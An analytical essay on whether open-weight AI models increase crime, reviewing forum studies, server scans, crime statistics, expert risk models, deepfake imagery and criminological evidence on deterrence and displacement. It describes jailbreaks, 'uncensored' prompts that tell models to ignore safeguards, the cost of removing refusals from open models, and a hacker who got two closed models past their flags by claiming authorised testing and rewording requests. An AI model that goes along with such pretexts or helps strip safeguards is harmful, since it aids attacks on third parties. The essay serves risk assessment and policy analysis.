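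Dupont and colleagues got similar results from different data. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors cybercrime forums, including some that are invitation-only. A search for discussions of AI's malicious uses returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163 of them, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. They found growing curiosity about AI and attempts to misuse legal tools and build criminal ones, but also doubts about whether AI worked, what it would do to members' businesses, and whether using it would put them at risk.

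Many of the discussions were about whether AI was any use, so those 1,661 people should not be counted as adopters. Dupont and colleagues instead use the sociologist Everett Rogers' theory of how innovations spread. According to Rogers, people adopt a tool sooner if it has a clear advantage, fits their needs and values, is simple, is easy to try out, and produces results that others can see. An open-weight model is free to try and using it leaves no record with its developer, but it is harder to set up than a chatbot on a website.

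The forum posts suggest the difficulty mattered more. By late 2024, jailbreaks for the big hosted chatbots usually stopped working within a week. Some members turned to models they could run themselves, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't change their copy. But these models were slower and generally much worse, and they needed a lot of computing power. Most of the adoption Hughes and colleagues saw was of mainstream commercial products.

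### Why talk is a poor measure of use

Both studies may miss the most capable offenders, who have good reasons to keep successful methods to themselves. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were making a big difference, they would expect people to be selling tools and guides based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for methods that people can package and sell, but weaker for offenders who can already do what they want with an ordinary coding assistant, because they have nothing to sell.

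Discussion can even fall as use grows. Threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method worked, so people who had shared tips while learning had less to discuss once they knew what to do.

They also tried to measure directly how often AI had helped someone past an obstacle, by having a small version of OpenAI's gpt-oss label every thread. The model put 106 threads (0.1%) in the category for people who had overcome a barrier. This number is not a reliable count of newcomers. When the researchers read the threads the model had picked out, about a fifth were unrelated to AI coding, and the specific labels were almost always wrong.

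### Signs of wider use in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were also doing. Most of this was routine software work for illegal businesses. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and in a typical thread someone announced a finished project and then failed to make money from it.

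In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that the barriers to criminal use were starting to fall. Open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the best closed ones, underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services, and hackers were getting used to working with AI. In an attack called JadePuffer, one person used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim. An agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds during the operation. In another case, a lone hacker took 72 hours to complete an attack on cloud systems that would normally have taken weeks.

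An analyst quoted by Axios had doubts about JadePuffer. The model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attacker had encrypted the data in a way that left the victim unable to recover it, so there was no reason to pay. The same analyst said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models take more expertise and computing power. This matches what forum members said.

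These reports and the forum study are compatible, because AI could help a few offenders greatly without changing much for the rest. The 100,000 forum threads show what most people manage with AI, while an unusual attack shows what one person can do. But total harm may depend mostly on the few who benefit greatly. If 1% of 10,000 hackers become 50 times as productive and the others don't change, the total rises by 49%, even though nearly everyone in a random sample of those hackers would have gained nothing.

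Newer reports mostly describe AI speeding up crimes that people already commit. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes a criminal market that trades prompts, tools and access to models for use in existing kinds of fraud, and puts less effort into building new models. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study that found criminals using AI agents to carry out attack campaigns autonomously.

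Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that criminal forums now offer an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a company's hosted model at the account holder's expense. Hughes and colleagues had looked for serious hacking tools of this kind and found none on sale. By their argument, such products are a sign that AI has begun to make a real difference, although a single tool does not amount to a market. Pogorelec also cites the security company Bitsight's finding that criminals' talk about AI agents had risen by 67%. This figure measures interest, which can be only loosely connected to use, as the early threads on article writing show.

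Logs of attackers' prompts are better evidence than what attackers tell each other, because the logs record actual use. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers, which were running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The analysis is about cloud-based AI, so it can't show what share of attackers prefer open-weight models. Attackers whose logs end up with a security company may also be more careless than most.

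AI might also create offenders without helping anyone commit a crime. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the forum study, notes that many forum members feared losing their day jobs in IT, which could push them and others further into crime. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that the security company Sophos found people on underground forums with similar worries about work. If these fears are right, m could rise because of AI in general, and withholding one model would do almost nothing to prevent that.

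All the forum data also predate GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August 2026. Forum members had complained that the models they could run themselves weren't good enough, which may no longer be true for hacking. Their complaint about computing power still holds.

### The 7.5% figure from exposed servers

Some researchers have looked for open-weight models in use rather than for people discussing them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 computers across 130 countries that were reachable by anyone on the internet and running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own machine.

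According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, the researchers judged that 7.5% of the system prompts they could see "could potentially enable harmful activity". System prompts are the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, and the researchers could see them for only about a quarter of the models they observed. The 7.5% is therefore not a share of all the servers, and it doesn't show that about 13,000 of them are criminal.

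The researchers could read the prompts for only a quarter of the models. Of those, 7.5% had potentially harmful prompts, which is about 1.9% of all the models. The true share could be anywhere from 1.9%, if none of the unseen prompts were harmful, to about 77%, if all of them were. It is probably much closer to 1.9%, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unseen prompts. SentinelLABS gives a firmer but much smaller number. At least 201 of the computers, or about one in 870, used standard "uncensored" prompts that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

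Neither number is a count of offenders. A prompt that could enable harm may come from a security researcher or someone writing violent fiction. A server's owner may be a victim, because outsiders can use an exposed machine to write spam at the owner's expense. The scan also misses criminals who keep Ollama's default setting, which accepts connections only from the user's own computer.

The study shows that self-hosting is common. The most common size of self-hosted model was eight to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that worry people who evaluate hacking ability. The total of 175,108 is generous even as a count of working servers, because about 23,000 computers accounted for most of the activity and 36% of the total appeared only once.

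### Crime reports before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to check whether crime rose after a model came out. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this with two public databases. System administrators use AbuseIPDB to report internet addresses that behave maliciously, and people use Chainabuse to report cryptocurrency scams. Luu and Samuel fitted this equation to the weekly totals:

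Reports = starting level + (trend × weeks) + jump + (change in trend × weeks since release)

The last two terms apply only after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The jump captures a sudden change at that date, and the change in trend captures a gradual change after it.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
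| Reports in total | 464 million | 281,115 |
| Trend before ChatGPT, per week | +14,110 | +4 |
| Jump at release, in weekly reports | +1.12 million | +722 |
| Change in trend afterwards, per week | −16,670 (not statistically significant) | +10 |

The jumps are about 24% for malicious addresses and 76% for cryptocurrency scams, relative to the level that the earlier trend predicts for the end of November 2022.

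But other things changed around the time ChatGPT was released. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed in the same month, and a collapse like that gives fraudsters worried customers to target. Reports can also increase because more people start using a database. A comparison series would help. For example, a similar jump in reports of a crime that a chatbot couldn't assist would point to another cause. When Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin, the jump in scam reports remained, but the change in trend was no longer statistically significant. They advise caution about causes.

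The timing is also odd. Criminals would have needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, so its release should mainly have made the trend steeper. But the trend for malicious addresses became almost flat afterwards.

Even if ChatGPT caused every additional report, the study would reveal little about open weights, because ChatGPT is a hosted model that a company monitors. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, near the end of the period the data cover, and the equation has no separate term for this or any other open release. Isolating the effect of open weights would require a crime for which criminals mainly use open models, a release that clearly improved on the tools they had, and, for comparison, a similar crime that the release could not have affected.

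### What experts estimate

Without a direct measurement, analysts can ask experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray and Quarks of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, and their colleagues applied the method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to nine kinds of cyberattack. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the team compared the yearly losses expected if attackers got no real benefit from AI with those expected if they had unrestricted use of the best models of late 2025.

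Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. In some scenarios, AI increased losses mainly by adding attackers, and in others mainly by raising their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

The seven-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

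The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But disagreement about quantities also grew as the experts considered more capable models, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

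If experts put the number of attackers between 100 and 1,000 and the chance of success between 10% and 15%, the expected number of successes ranges from 10 to 150, and nearly all of that range comes from the number of attackers. The simulated experts were also least reliable on quantities. In the scenario that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower.

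More data could reduce the disagreement, but little is available. Murray and colleagues point out that criminals don't publish how many people they employ or how many campaigns they run, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Experts therefore have almost no record of how many people attempt ransomware now when they are asked to estimate how many more would attempt it with a better model.

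The models also assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. If only a tenth of attackers used a newly released model, the added harm would be much smaller than if all of them did, unless that tenth did most of the damage. Even if all nine models were otherwise perfect, they would need to be combined with the kind of evidence about adoption that the forum studies tried to collect.

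### Sexual images

Open-weight models play a much larger part in making sexual images than in hacking. Offenders adapt open image generators with small add-on files for producing a particular face, body or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models that could produce images of a specific real person, most of them on the website Civitai. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Of the people depicted, 96% were women, ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

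People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times per model on average. Downloads overcount users, because a collector may download hundreds of models and the same person may fetch a file again after deleting it. If the average user downloaded 100 models, there were about 150,000 users, and if the average was three, there were about five million. Not every user was an offender, because although many of the models were clearly meant for sexual images, some users will have wanted an actor's face for a harmless joke. The number of downloads also doesn't measure output, because one person can use a single file to make thousands of images.

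Download counts also miss offenders, because many people who make these images use an app or pay someone instead of downloading a model themselves. Hughes and colleagues found a forum advertisement from early 2023 that offered to make "any girl nude" for $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. If the seller used a downloaded model, it would count as one download however many customers there were.

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people what they have done. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 1.8% said they had perpetrated such abuse in some form. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child-protection charity Thorn reported that 2% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 had made deepfake nudes of someone else. In a country with 50 million adults, 1.8% would be 900,000 offenders.

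Thorn's 2% is only about 24 people, so a few careless or joking answers would change it noticeably. Other respondents will have hidden what they did. Both figures count people who have ever offended, whereas m is the share who offend in a given year. Neither shows how many offenders used an open-weight model, since users of an app usually can't tell which model it runs on.

For child sexual abuse imagery, the best-known figures count images and videos rather than offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. An increase that steep is strong evidence that the tools improved and offenders adopted them, but much weaker evidence of how many offenders there are. A few people could have made most of the videos, and the total also depends on where the charity's analysts looked.

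Hosted models can also make this crime easy. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban the platform. Grok's image generator was hosted, and its users needed no technical skill. An open release may add few offenders if a hosted service already allows such images, but it could add many if all hosted services block them.

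Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices that forum sellers charge for these images as a sign of how well safeguards work. Customers will pay someone else only if making the images themselves is difficult or risky. A sharp fall in price soon after an open release would suggest that the release had made the images easier to produce, though competition between sellers could also lower prices.

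## How many people a given amount of effort stops

Forum members complained that models they ran themselves were slow and awkward to use, and most stayed with commercial chatbots. Fairly small inconveniences can evidently change which tool an offender uses, but it is harder to show that they change how many people offend. The best-known evidence on that question comes from the British gas supply.

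### Gas and car keys

In 1958, about half of the people who killed themselves in England and Wales used domestic gas, which contained carbon monoxide because suppliers made it from coal. To save money, suppliers switched to gas made from oil and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides declined in both sexes and every age group as the carbon monoxide content fell. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) examined the figures into the late 1970s and considered their implications for crime.

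| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Between 1963 and 1975, the yearly number of suicides fell by 35%, while suicides kept increasing in most other European countries. Gas suicides fell by 2,345 a year and other suicides rose by 324. Even if switching explains all of that rise, only about one in seven of the people who would have used gas found another method. Comparing 1958 with 1977 suggests more switching, because gas suicides fell by 2,629 while other suicides rose by 1,275. But more than half of that rise came before 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only 269, so switching can't account for most of the early increase.

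Clarke and Mayhew concluded that people choose suicide when their moral restraints are weak and they have a method that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. They argued that if an obstacle can prevent an act with such strong motives, obstacles should also prevent crimes, most of which matter less to the people who commit them.

Later research was less clear-cut. In *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester reviewed ten years of studies on access to lethal methods and found that restricting access had a clearer effect on suicide than on homicide. The effect of making gas safer also varied between countries. Suicides by other methods rose in the Netherlands, but people did not appear to switch methods in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

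Suicide is a poor guide to crime for other reasons too. A suicidal crisis may pass while the obstacle is still in place, whereas a fraudster will still want money next month. Fraudsters can also buy tools from each other and share tricks. People can undo a model's safeguards, whereas householders could not put the carbon monoxide back into their gas.

Car theft is a closer comparison, because thieves look for ways around new security. From October 1998, the European Union required every new car to have an electronic immobiliser, which prevents hot-wiring because the engine won't start without the right key. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) compared Dutch theft rates for cars built before and after the change. They estimate that the device cut the overall risk of car theft by about half on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who turned to older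 cars. They found no evidence that thieves had switched to stealing motorcycles.

*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in seven countries. In the five years after half of a country's vehicles had immobilisers, recorded thefts fell by 34% to 46%. Thefts in England and Wales were already falling by then, so Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with a quarter to a half of the total drop there. The police did not get better at solving vehicle crimes, which suggests that immobilisers worked by making theft harder rather than riskier.

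Thieves took about ten years to find a way of disabling immobilisers. According to van Ours and Vollaard, the method required preparation and technical knowledge, which made it too difficult for many occasional thieves. By 2016, people could buy equipment to disable immobilisers, but few thieves seemed to be using it. Morgan and colleagues thought the price and the need to plan ahead might be deterring them, but worried that most thieves just hadn't heard of the equipment yet.

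The comparison with AI is weakest here. A thief who defeats one immobiliser still has to defeat the next, and other thieves need their own equipment. But once someone has removed a model's safeguards, anyone can copy the modified model.

### Effort as a curve

An obstacle usually stops only some would-be offenders, so its effect can be described by a curve that gives the share still trying after a given time. Righetti estimates such a curve for lone attackers who want to make a biological weapon, starting with those willing to spend at least a month on it.

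| Time spent | Share still trying | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | |
| 3 months | 32% | 20% to 60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7% to 40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2% to 30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1% to 20% |

Under the central values, the share of people still trying after t months is about 1/t, so half of those remaining drop out each time the required effort doubles.

Righetti based this curve on several weak sources that roughly agree. Rose Hadshar, who also helped with the estimates of intent, judged how long the planning took in 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Planning lasted three months in at least 46% of them and a year in at least 23%. In 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, the shares were at least 67% and 7%. Specialists and superforecasters gave broadly similar answers in a survey. Righetti also checked the curve against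 how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses, for which there is at least plenty of data.

The plots could make people seem more or less persistent than they are. Many ended because the police arrested someone, and the plotters might otherwise have carried on for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks seldom appear in any record, so the recorded plots overrepresent persistent people. Righetti also uses one curve for everybody, although biology PhDs may keep trying for longer because they expect to succeed.

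Suppose a model lets someone do in three months what used to take twelve. The share of people who keep working long enough to finish rises fourfold, from 8% to 32%, and three quarters of those who finish would have given up without the model.

Completing the work doesn't guarantee success. The typical survey respondent thought a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus in a working laboratory after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after twelve. The calculation below combines these figures with the perseverance curve for 1,000 graduates who would each spend at least a month trying. It assigns each person the success rate for the last of these milestones they reach, and assumes that nobody now succeeds in under three months.

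| When they would give up | People | Successes now | Successes if work is four times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 680 | 0 | 14.8 |
| 3 to 6 months | 160 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| 6 to 12 months | 80 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| After 12 months or more | 80 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.7 | 37.2 |

The current total of 9.7 is close to the 1% laboratory success rate that Righetti uses for graduates. The 80 most persistent people account for 58% of it. (Righetti gets 63% using the survey's own figures for perseverance.)

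With the faster model, six weeks of work achieves as much as six months does now, and three months as much as a year. About half of the first group would last six weeks, so they would succeed at the old six-month rate, and the others at the three-month rate. The number of successes nearly quadruples, and 90% of the increase comes from people who now give up within six months. Most would-be attackers are in that group, and their current chance of success is close to zero.

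This calculation understates the gain for the most persistent people. The survey has no figures beyond twelve months, so it keeps their chance of success at 7% even though they could now do the equivalent of four years' work. If their chance doubled, they would add another 5.6 successes, but people who give up early would still account for most of the increase.

The size of the increase depends on how quickly people give up. Making the work four times faster would double the number of people who complete it at one end of Righetti's range for the shape of the curve, and multiply it by almost nine at the other.

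Smaller time savings have much less effect. Cutting a twelve-month task to nine months raises the share of people who last long enough from 8% to only 11%. Righetti therefore thinks a model may need to speed up novices' work a lot before many more of them succeed. This is fairly reassuring about models that only reduce the amount people have to read.

However, the curve starts with people who are already willing to spend a month, so it leaves out anyone who might begin a three-month project but would never begin a twelve-month one. Those people would increase m, the share who try, and the perseverance data can't show how many there are.

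### From testers' hours to abandoned attempts

Safeguards can add back some of the time that a model saves people who misuse it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the added time and convert it into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is a hypothetical hosted assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work.

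Experts first write a set of requests that someone trying to misuse the model would need answered. The developer then pays a red team to get past the assistant's safeguards and obtain those answers. The developer records how many requests each tester has got answered after a given number of hours, and adds time for account bans, which a separate team measures by trying to get around the company's identity checks. Finally, the developer combines and extrapolates the testers' results to produce a curve for the time it takes to evade the safeguards.

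To estimate how many attempts this delay would stop, the developer needs two more curves. The first shows the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of time with an unrestricted model. The second shows how long people are willing to spend, much like Righetti's perseverance curve. Experts estimate both, using tests of the model's capabilities for the first.

Suppose a novice makes Q requests a week and needs r answers. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q weeks. Evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) weeks. Clymer and colleagues connect the chances of success with and without safeguards by the equation

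p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The novice can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer, and some people will give up first. The expected yearly harm is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success given how long people are willing to keep going. To find the assistant's contribution, the developer subtracts the harm expected if nobody had the assistant.

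For example, suppose a novice needs 130 answers and makes ten requests a week, so the work would take 13 weeks with an unrestricted model. If evading the safeguards takes another 13 weeks, the project takes six months instead of three. On Righetti's curve, 32% of people who would spend at least a month would last three months, and 16% would last six. The safeguards would therefore make 160 of every 1,000 such people give up work they would otherwise have completed.

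This method assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it counts people who give up partway but not people who never start because they have heard that the safeguards are hard to get around. For a hosted model with good safeguards, it may therefore underestimate how many people the safeguards stop.

A developer could do most of this for an open-weight model too, by estimating how much time the unrestricted model saves and how long people are willing to spend. But the safety case also relies on the claims that the safeguards stay in place and keep working, and that the developer corrects a rising risk within a month of noticing it. Neither claim is true once the weights are public.

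Clymer and colleagues test the second claim with a simulation in which somebody discovers a universal jailbreak, one that works for any question. The risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers still have work to do. The developer can use that time to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. If the weights are public, the developer can do neither for copies people have already downloaded, so the risk keeps rising towards the level of a model without safeguards.

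Part of their evidence for the first claim is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, but the thousands of modified versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face show that it is false for those models.

E(r) also differs between hosted and open-weight models. With a hosted model, the time spent on evasion tends to grow with the number of requests, because the developer keeps fixing the weaknesses that people use. With an open-weight model, most people spend only as long as it takes to download a modified version. The 13 weeks in the example might shrink to an afternoon, and the share of people who persist long enough would return to about 32%.

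### What it costs to misuse an open model

| Cost | For the first person | For people who use that person's version |
|---|---|---|
| Running a small model | An ordinary laptop | The same |
| Running GLM-5.3 | Hardware that can hold at least 217 GB, owned or rented | The same, or nothing if somebody hosts it for them |
| Removing refusals | About $1,200 for GLM-5.3, by Vonk's estimate | A search and a download |
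| Undoing training that resists tampering | Possibly minutes of computing and tens of dollars, plus suitable data | A search and a download |
| The rest of the crime | Anything from an evening to several years | The same |

For most people, then, the main costs are the hardware and the crime itself.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training models so that later changes don't easily bring back harmful behaviour. They usually measure such a defence by how many training steps, or small updates to the weights, it survives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that developers often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked these defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge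 and fluency.

Even a defence that survived thousands of training steps might not add much effort, because an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars (though probably more for GLM-5.3, because it is so large). A delay of a few minutes is invisible on a curve that runs over months. Collecting the right training data might take longer than the computing, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is. The 2026 review concludes that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a defence can do is make this sufficiently laborious.

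Filtering the training data is more promising, because users cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biological threats before training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this greatly reduced what the models knew about the subject, and the effect survived thousands of steps of later training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

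Refusal training delays attackers only until somebody publishes a version of the model with the refusals removed. Filtering the training data reduces the time the model saves an attacker. Somebody could still retrain a filtered model on the missing material and publish it, but they would need to find the material and probably understand it, which might be hard for someone who can modify a model but knows no biology.

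An easier way around filtering, however, is to give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Models increasingly search the web, so what a model remembers may matter less than what it can look up. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and models that have learned about a subject may likewise search it better than filtered ones, but the review found no direct test of this on large models. If so, filtering would still slow down novices, who don't know which documents they need, more than experts, who do.

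Results also differ between models and subjects. Wallace and colleagues found that filtering made little difference to gpt-oss, possibly because of how OpenAI did it. In other studies, filtering worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering that limits a model's hacking ability might also make it worse at defending computers, because the two depend on much of the same knowledge. So filtering could raise the effort needed for biological attacks, but there is little reason yet to expect the same for hacking.

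### Casual and committed offenders

Critics of such measures argue that the most dangerous people will put in the extra effort. A 2009 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, stated that "a determined adversary cannot be prevented from obtaining very dangerous biological materials". Many of the experts Righetti interviewed agreed with this in some form. Lone attackers also often have plenty of time. One American study that Righetti cites found an average of 1,900 days between a lone attacker's first preparations and arrest.

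The perseverance curve partly supports this view. If the share still trying after t months is 1/t, a safeguard that adds d months to a task of t months stops d/(t + d) of the people who would otherwise have completed it. One extra month stops half of them if the task took one month, a quarter if it took three, and one in thirteen if it took twelve. A safeguard that adds only a weekend would stop almost none of the people prepared to spend a year on an attack.

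But determined people can still fail when the task is technically difficult. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than any lone attacker, yet it failed several times to make biological weapons such as anthrax. It then gave up on them and made sarin instead, which it used to kill people. Research has also found that many lone attackers are incompetent and make practical mistakes.

No comparable curve exists for people who spend an evening on a crime, such as a teenager making a fake nude. Righetti's curve starts at one month, and extending it to a few hours would be unwise. But if people react to added effort relative to what they expected, an extra hour could put off many casual offenders. An app that somebody has already built around a modified model would also matter more to them, because it removes most of the effort they would have faced.

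Studies of car theft support the same conclusion. Farrell and Brown (2016) found that better vehicle security reduced temporary theft, such as joyriding, faster and further than it reduced permanent theft. Morgan and colleagues concluded that security deterred all but the most committed thieves. Some of the remaining thieves switched to burgling homes for car keys or robbing drivers, which does more harm than hot-wiring an empty car.

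How much effort matters depends partly on whether we measure the number of offenders or the harm they do. Suppose an obstacle stops 60% of 10,000 casual offenders but only 5% of 100 committed ones, and each committed offender does 200 times as much harm as a casual one. The number of offenders falls by 59%, but total harm falls by only 23%.

The critics are therefore often right about who causes most of the harm today. In the calculation for science graduates, the 80 people who would keep going for a year or more produced over half of the successes, and safeguards that add a few days of work would hardly affect them. But nearly all of the additional successes from a much faster model came from people who currently give up, so a developer who considers only determined attackers would miss most of the increase.

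## Whether people denied the model would use something else

People denied a model can give up, keep trying to get it or use another one. Because using another model is the obvious workaround, some security writers conclude that withholding one is pointless. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on better computer security instead.

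Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. He had little skill and often gave vague instructions, leaving the models to work out the details. He told them he was carrying out authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each flag by rewording his request. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer.

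If that is right, withholding another model of the same quality would not stop someone like him. But the example is weak evidence about a model that can do things no available model can. People denied such a model would have to use weaker tools, so they might commit fewer or less damaging crimes. The substitution share leaves these people out.

Critics of locks and cameras made much the same argument for decades, and criminologists have tested it many times.

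### How often ordinary crime moves

The best-known test is Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. It covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits, with 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's police guide *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by type.

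| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26% figure is the share of observations in which some crime seemed to move, and an observation counts the same whether two burglars moved or two hundred, so it would be a mistake to use it as the substitution share. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved to nearby places with the amount prevented in only 13 of the evaluations. In those, on average, less crime moved than the measure had prevented.

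The breakdown is also less reassuring for AI than the totals. Diffusion was as common as displacement overall only because it was so common for places. For the other four types combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. Somebody who switches from one AI model to another is changing method. Only 49 observations covered changes of method, and most of those came from studies poorly designed to detect them.

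Interviews with offenders come closer to measuring the share of people who would turn to an alternative. In a 1984 study of burglars by Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took it as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Burglars may not do what they tell researchers, and those who gave up for the day may have tried again later.

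Later reviews have mostly agreed with Guerette and Bowers. In *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of policing concentrated on small, high-crime areas. They concluded that crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding streets than to move into them. However, only about 40% of the studies reported results on displacement.

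A very large experiment in Bogotá had a different result. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime seemed to fall modestly on the treated streets and move to nearby ones, and the researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. Property crime moved most easily. In an earlier version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with a lasting motive, such as money, are more likely to move elsewhere than people who commit crimes of passion.

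Most of this research looks for displacement only nearby. A typical study compares the treated area with a ring of streets around it and with a similar area elsewhere. This makes sense for burglary, because burglars prefer places they know. But if the displaced crime spreads thinly over a whole city, researchers can't distinguish the increase from ordinary variation. They will also miss offenders who move to another police district or switch to a crime that victims seldom report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud as an example of a hard-to-detect crime. Many studies also end too early to detect offenders learning a new method. *Appendix A* of the center's guide warns that many of the evaluations were too weak to support confident conclusions about displacement.

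The guide predicts more displacement among career criminals, people who need money for drugs, and people who already know another way to commit the crime. By that reasoning, a professional fraudster who already uses three chatbots would be little affected if denied a fourth, while a teenager who has only heard of one image generator might give up if denied it. But displacement is not automatic, even among people who want money. Swedish banks' customers suffered much less cheque fraud after new identity checks came in, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes.

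### Attack-for-hire websites

A closer comparison comes from online crime, where websites called "booters" sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it can't respond. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need almost no skill. Many attacks are on other people's home connections, often during online games. If one booter disappears, a customer can in principle find another in minutes.

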